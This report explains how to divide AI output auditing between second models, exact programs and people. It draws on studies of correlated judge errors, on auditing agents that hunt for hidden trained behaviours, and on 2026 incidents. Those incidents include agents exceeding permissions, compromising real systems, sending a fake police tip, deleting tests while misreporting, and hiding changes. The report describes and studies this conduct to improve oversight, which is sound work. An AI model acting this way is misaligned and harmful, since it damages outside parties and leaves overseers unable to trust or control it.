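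Of the errors that either of two Opus sessions found, both found 52 percent on average. When one session used Opus and the other GPT-5.4, the average overlap was 46 percent. With Opus and Gemini Flash, the overlap was 37 percent, partly because Flash found fewer errors.

Larger studies find strong correlations between the errors of models from different developers. Song reports that Kim and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If both picked a wrong answer at random on a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. But some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would agree more often than that.

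Models also share errors when they judge work by others. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied judges that score a text against a list of criteria. Three were fast language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Two others, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, give a probability for each permitted score instead of writing text. This difference in design might have led to different errors.

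Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 84 most confident disagreements with human raters, 12 from each of seven sets of texts. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these, and 96.0 percent repeated Jev's wrong score. The researchers estimated that independent errors would have produced 50.3 percent, based on how often each model gave that wrong score to other texts with the same criterion and the same human score. For the Decider's confident errors, 86.5 percent of verdicts repeated the wrong score, compared with an estimated 47.9 percent for independent errors.

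Many of these errors may be disputable. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts with more than one rater, 62 were on texts where the raters had disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that the criteria didn't mention, in which case any careful reader of the criteria would have given the score counted as wrong. This would also fit the finding that the judges agreed more with one another than with people on all seven sets. Contreras's judge models likewise gave responsiveness ratings that were closer to the models' self-reports than people's ratings were.

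Models from different vendors may still share training data. The Decider is a further-trained Qwen model, and its published training code uses labels written by a model from the same family as the OpenAI judge in the same experiment. Jev's developer and the makers of the three language models have not disclosed their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of it overlaps.

Voting did not solve the problem. In none of the experiments was a panel of judges significantly more accurate than its best member.

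### Do more capable models share more errors?

Kim and colleagues found that larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across developers. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, another group led by Goel (2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. (This is not the team behind *The Knowing-Saying Gap*.)

These studies measure how similar the models' errors are, not how many they share, so their results don't necessarily argue against using a strong model as the second reviewer. Suppose two weak models both miss the same 30 of 100 questions and give the same wrong answer on 15 of them. Two strong models both miss the same 5 and give the same wrong answer on 4. The strong pair has a higher share of matching errors (80 percent compared with 50) but fewer of them (4 compared with 15). Comparing the strong pair's answers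 therefore leaves fewer errors undetected, but it exposes a smaller share of the questions both models get wrong.

Mistakes in the answer key could add to the effect. As models improve, a larger share of their recorded errors may come from questions where the key is wrong. On those questions, two models that both give the correct answer appear to share an error.

Direct tests with stronger reviewers are less discouraging. Rao and Callison-Burch replaced the three fast judges with more expensive models from the same vendors. The new judges repeated 94.8 percent of Jev's confident errors, hardly a change, but the share for the Decider's errors fell from 86.5 to 79.8 percent. Two of the three expensive models were older than the fast ones they replaced, so this is a weak test of whether more capable reviewers do better. Lu and colleagues found that better solvers accepted slightly fewer wrong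 answers from other model families.

### Choosing an auditor

A simple rule would be to pick a capable reviewer from another model family. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions that contained a misleading cue. The cue was a claim that most people or leading experts favoured a certain option, an irrelevant detail about that option, or a statement that the user believed it was correct. Qwen2.5-72B answered first. A second model then received the same question and cue, along with Qwen's reasoning and answer but no warning about the cue, and gave the final answer.

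Without an auditor, Qwen averaged 77.6 percent accuracy across the four cues. The table shows how five models from other families did on the same questions, both alone and as auditors.

| Model | Right when answering alone | Right when auditing Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| GLM-5 | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 84.6% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 60.5% |

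Only GPT-4o clearly improved Qwen's answers. Kimi was the best of the five models when answering alone but the worst auditor. After its audit, Qwen's answers were worse than before and much worse than Kimi's own.

Wang and colleagues argue that a good auditor has to overturn the particular kind of biased reasoning that the first model produces, but this can't be the whole explanation. When the cue was a claim that a majority supported an option, Qwen alone was right 83 percent of the time, but only 40 percent of the answers were right after Kimi's audit. Kimi must have turned right answers into wrong ones on at least 43 percent of the questions. Either it gave too little weight to Qwen's right answers, or it combined the two sources of information in a way that made it more susceptible to the cue.

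The experiment doesn't show whether model family matters. In its only same-family pair, Qwen2.5-72B audited the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. This pair averaged 80.7 percent, better than four of the five cross-family pairs. Qwen2.5-72B never audited itself or another model of the same family and size.

Difference in behaviour was no better a guide to how well a model audits. Wang and colleagues estimated how differently the models behave from their responses to five prompts. GPT-4o, the best auditor, was about as close to Qwen as models from the same family usually are, and Kimi was the most distant. Lu and colleagues found the reverse, and five prompts and five auditors are too few to overturn their result.

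Choosing auditors with a small trial worked better than either rule. Wang and colleagues tried each auditor on half of the questions, chose one for each type of cue, and tested those choices on the other half. They chose GLM-5 when the user stated an opinion and GPT-4o for the other three cues. The final answers were right 88.4 percent of the time, compared with 82.4 percent when GPT-4o audited everything and 80.5 percent with no audit. When they used only the models' distance and their accuracy when answering alone, the method selected Kimi every time and the final answers were right 66.0 percent of the time. Real users don't label their misleading cues, so a developer would also need a way to recognise the type.

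### Judging work that has no answer key

A trial of this kind needs known right answers, and a research plan or strategy may have none. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge such work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of other researchers only 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. After the discussion, judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident matched 68 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs that had a confident judgement and a clear gap in score, and they estimate that other researchers would agree on these pairs 77 percent of the time.

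Of 19 models tested from eight developers, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences most often, at 60 percent. All the others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on most other tests. Each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. Because so few models scored above chance, switching to a reviewer from a different developer would have achieved little.

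Some of the models' failures were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions included the researchers' guidance not to. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions but, judging by its overall score, on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. A second model with the same bias would have repeated the error.

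The test does not measure self-preference, because Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every pair. It may also understate what people and models could do with more effort. A reader in the forum discussion of *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including time spent discussing it, and that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. Extra effort did help Fable 5, which scored 48 percent at its lowest reasoning setting and 60 percent at its highest.

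Models do much better when they can test their judgements against results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human attempt on each problem using less than half as much computing for its experiments. This result is not directly comparable with the TASTE scores, because TASTE tested older models on a different task, choosing between proposals. But in *TasteVal* a bad idea produces a bad result, which the model can use to correct its next decision. Using a different model to review a proposal does not provide that feedback.

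## How to divide an audit between models, programs and people

Auditors can check an output using a second model, programs, usage logs, repeated runs or people. The main task in planning an audit is to match each kind of failure with a check that can draw on evidence of it.

### Planning the audit

1. List the failures that matter, and note how much harm one undetected case would do. This determines how many false alarms are worth tolerating. "The agent deletes customer records" belongs on the list even if nobody has seen it happen.
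2. Ask where the evidence of each failure lies.
3. Assign each failure to a checker that can see this evidence. If no checker can, start recording the evidence first.
4. Test each checker on known faults mixed with sound outputs, using faults that the model made unprompted where possible. Human reviewers need the same test.
5. Have a person read a random sample of the outputs that passed.
6. Repeat the tests whenever a new model replaces the writer or the reviewer.

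| Failure | Where the evidence lies | First checker | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that does not work | The result of running it | A program | Deciding whether the tests cover what users need |
| A claim that its source does not support | The source | A model that sees the source | Reading a sample of passed claims |
| Wrong length or a malformed file | The text | A program | Checking the program's verdicts |
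| A table that runs off the page | The displayed page | A program that measures the page | Looking at unusual layouts |
| Overspending | The usage log | A program that reads the log | Setting the limit |
| An unstable answer | Other runs | Repeated runs | Deciding which differences matter |
| An action outside the agent's permission | The record of its actions | A program that filters, then a model that reads | Judging the flagged cases |
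| A weak plan or argument | Partly in results that don't exist yet | A person | Most of the work |

The sample in step 5 estimates how much the checkers miss, but it won't find every fault. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are faulty, and a checker flags 70 percent of these and 10 percent of the sound ones. It passes 8,880 outputs, 60 of them faulty, so a random sample of 300 passed outputs would contain about two faulty ones. If the sample contains none, the share of faulty outputs among those passed is probably below 1 percent (with 95 percent confidence), provided the reader would have noticed a fault.

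### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss a share p of the faults, and a fault gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens to p² of the faults. If the misses have a correlation of r, the share is

both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The extra term is the covariance of the two checkers' misses, which is the correlation multiplied by the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p. When p is 0.3, the formula gives these results:

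| Correlation, r | Faults that both miss | Share of one checker's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 13.2% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 17.4% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 25.8% | 14% |

At r = 0.4, nearly twice as many faults get past both checkers as would if their misses were independent. Song's counts of the planted errors that Opus and GPT-5.4 found imply a correlation of about 0.31. Testers don't need to calculate r. They can run both checkers on the same known faults and count how many both miss.

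A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker flags 10 percent of the sound outputs, and their false alarms have a correlation of 0.4, together they flag 15.4 percent of them.

In many large audits, the second checker sees only what the first one flagged, so a fault is reported only if both catch it. With p = 0.3, they find 49 percent of the faults if their misses are independent and 57 percent at r = 0.4, compared with 70 percent for either checker alone. The first stage of such an audit should therefore miss very little, even if it raises many false alarms for the second stage to remove.

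### What an exact program adds

Suppose a model misses 30 of 100 faults, and a program could find 40 of the 100 by counting or comparing. Adding a second model whose misses correlate with the first model's at r = 0.4 cuts the number missed to about 17. Instead adding a program that catches all 40 countable or comparable faults, and none of the others, cuts it to 18 and costs almost nothing per output. Adding both cuts it to about 10.

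In general, the program matches the second model when countable faults make up a share (1 − p)(1 − r) of the total, which is 42 percent here. The more alike the two models' errors are, the smaller the share at which the program becomes the better choice. This calculation assumes that the program's rule is correct, but the earlier examples of miscounted sentences and misread comments show that it may not be. It also assumes that the model misses countable faults as often as other faults. If the model estimates word counts instead of counting, as GPT-4.1 did, the program adds more than the calculation suggests.

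A program cannot judge quality. It can confirm that a report has 800 words and five sources, but not that the sources support the argument. One person's opinion is not an exact standard either, since the researchers who scored proposals for *TASTE* hardly agreed with one another until they had discussed the proposals. A team that needs a standard for quality should have at least two people judge the same sample separately and then settle their differences.

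Some failures need to be checked by both a program and a reader. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a set of software tests. It deleted a failing test, mentioned this in its reasoning, and then told the user that it had converted the tests. A program that compares the tests before and after would reveal the deletion. A reader would have to judge whether the summary misled the user, because deleting a test is sometimes right.

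### What automated auditing agents find

The plan so far covers failures that are already listed. To look for others, an audit can use an auditing agent, a model that questions another model over many turns. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such agents work. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to confess. Before that step, many readily admitted their behaviour when asked, so self-reports can be informative until training discourages them.

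Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator and ran 16 investigations for each model and set of tools. In each one, Haiku wrote up to about 25,000 tokens and ended with ten guesses. The investigation succeeded if any guess matched the hidden behaviour.

| Tools available to the investigator | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
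| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

Petri, an earlier auditing agent from Anthropic, turns short scenario descriptions into long test conversations. Its transcripts made the investigator better at recognising some behaviours but worse at recognising others. With them, the investigator recognised a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a model's concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Investigators that read Petri's summaries put roughly a third as many questions to the model, and many used those questions to follow up problems suggested in the summaries.

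The investigator reliably found behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery and self-promotion, but had more trouble with behaviours that depend on the situation. For example, it rarely discovered by chatting that a model gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic. Another tool had the model write users' messages as well as replies, and some of these invented users said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

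The investigator also missed some problems despite having evidence of them. Petri's summaries described one model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems. A tool for reading its activations pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

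The investigator's success also depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, it succeeded in an average of 22.2 percent of runs across tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these groups a real model with an unwanted habit would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that habits instilled by this kind of narrow training may leave clearer traces than habits that emerge more gradually.

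These figures are hit rates. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour and the investigator had ten guesses, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. However, Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable investigator might do better.

Human auditors have also had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a model that Marks and colleagues built in 2025, and that Bricken and colleagues then had agents play the same auditing game so that it could be repeated. In a different game, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

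More recently, Anthropic used Petri to explore simulated deployments, and people reviewed the transcripts by hand. In some cases, agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. These case studies show that such failures can happen, but they don't measure how many an audit would find.

### How the October 2026 incidents came to light

Real incidents test a company's checks without anyone having to plant a fault. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers four kinds of action by Claude. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic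 considers the real-world impact minimal.

The incident with the form shows how long such an action can go unnoticed. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), an automated test had a model interact with randomly chosen websites, and on July 18 the model sent the police a made-up tip about an unsolved killing. The police website marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the incident 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The newspaper says an internal review found all four kinds of incident, and it doesn't mention any model reporting its own action. There is therefore no public evidence that self-reporting helped. The models might have disclosed the actions if asked, but a company can't rely on reports that it hasn't arranged to collect.

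Anthropic gave more detail about its search methods in a September assessment of four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Claude's prompts stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. At least two of the affected organisations had not noticed the activity themselves, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

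Anthropic found three of the four incidents by having agents search about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while assembling records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9 percent. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

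The second search divided the work well. A program can easily find an address, but deciding whether an agent has attacked a real company means reading what it did. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 77 years to read all 9.2 million. The most important error in the first search was leaving out a set of transcripts, and a better reviewer model could not have corrected it. People found the missing set because they were preparing the records for someone else.

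### What the models said about their actions

The same incidents show why an auditor should not treat a model's explanation as a finding. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, but it uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards this belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

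Researchers tested the explanation by changing the evidence and running the model again from the same point. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on what Mythos 5 did, although the model acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single results from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely than the model in the middle of its task to recognise that a system was real.

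Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. An internal research model at first concluded it was using a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped, though in most reruns it continued. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Developers can at least fix that last problem by giving agents a working way to stop and alert someone.

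The bias could also spread to a reviewer. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three main incidents. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. Claude Fable 5's usual safeguards would have blocked all three incidents, and a different set used in Anthropic's coding tool would have blocked two. Because these incidents were already known, the results don't show how well the monitors would handle an unfamiliar one.

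Anthropic's audit before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, partly because it included no exercise in which some signs suggested a simulation and others suggested reality. Even the right exercise may miss misbehaviour if it is run only a few times. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, five runs would have a 31 percent chance of showing no unsanctioned actions.

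The results also varied by model. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. An audit of one model is therefore weak evidence of the rate in its successor.

### How much to leave to models

Models can audit whole transcripts while the work is still going on, and they can read far more than people can. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after it replies. The server has already processed the conversation, so the assessment requires only a short extra instruction and a few tokens of output. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority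 ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Since June, the method has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

This is a favourable case for a model that checks its own conversation. The evidence is in the text, and the fault is usually in the user's request, so the model's leniency towards its own work should matter less. Someone still has to sort the correct flags from the false ones. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 conversations would produce 78 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. The comparison with another classifier also can't reveal misuse that both miss.

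Rare failures raise the same difficulty in coding. Zhang used a model to judge some 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely overstated their success in 1.8 percent of the public sessions. A judge that wrongly flagged 2 percent of sessions could produce that figure even if none contained such a failure. The team therefore had people review and rewrite the judge's criteria, which a model had drafted, and focused on avoiding false alarms in severe cases.

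Actions that are hard to reverse need to be checked before they run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier can respond quickly, and the person, who has access to other evidence, decides what happened.

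*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public list, offers some support for relying on monitoring. In 25 of its incidents, an agent exceeded its task and tried to conceal something, but no agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased its traces from the logs. Routine monitoring could therefore have caught them all if someone had applied it. But a list of documented incidents can't include any that left no trace, so it can't show how common such incidents are.

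Giving models a larger share of the work would be justified if they caught a high proportion of naturally occurring failures in a test that also included sound models and transcripts, or if model reviewers and the people who now check their work rarely missed the same failures. Evidence that auditing agents find the behaviours they now miss most often, across different kinds of training, would support using them with less human review before a release. People and programs should take over more of the checking if serious faults kept appearing in random samples of work that had passed review, or if model reviewers continued to accept a model's own account of its situation.

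A developer could measure the value of self-reports fairly easily by asking every agent, at the end of each run, whether it had done anything outside its instructions, then comparing the answers with what a later search of the logs finds. Even if agents reported only a modest share of incidents like the false tip, the developer could learn of those in a few minutes rather than 72 days.
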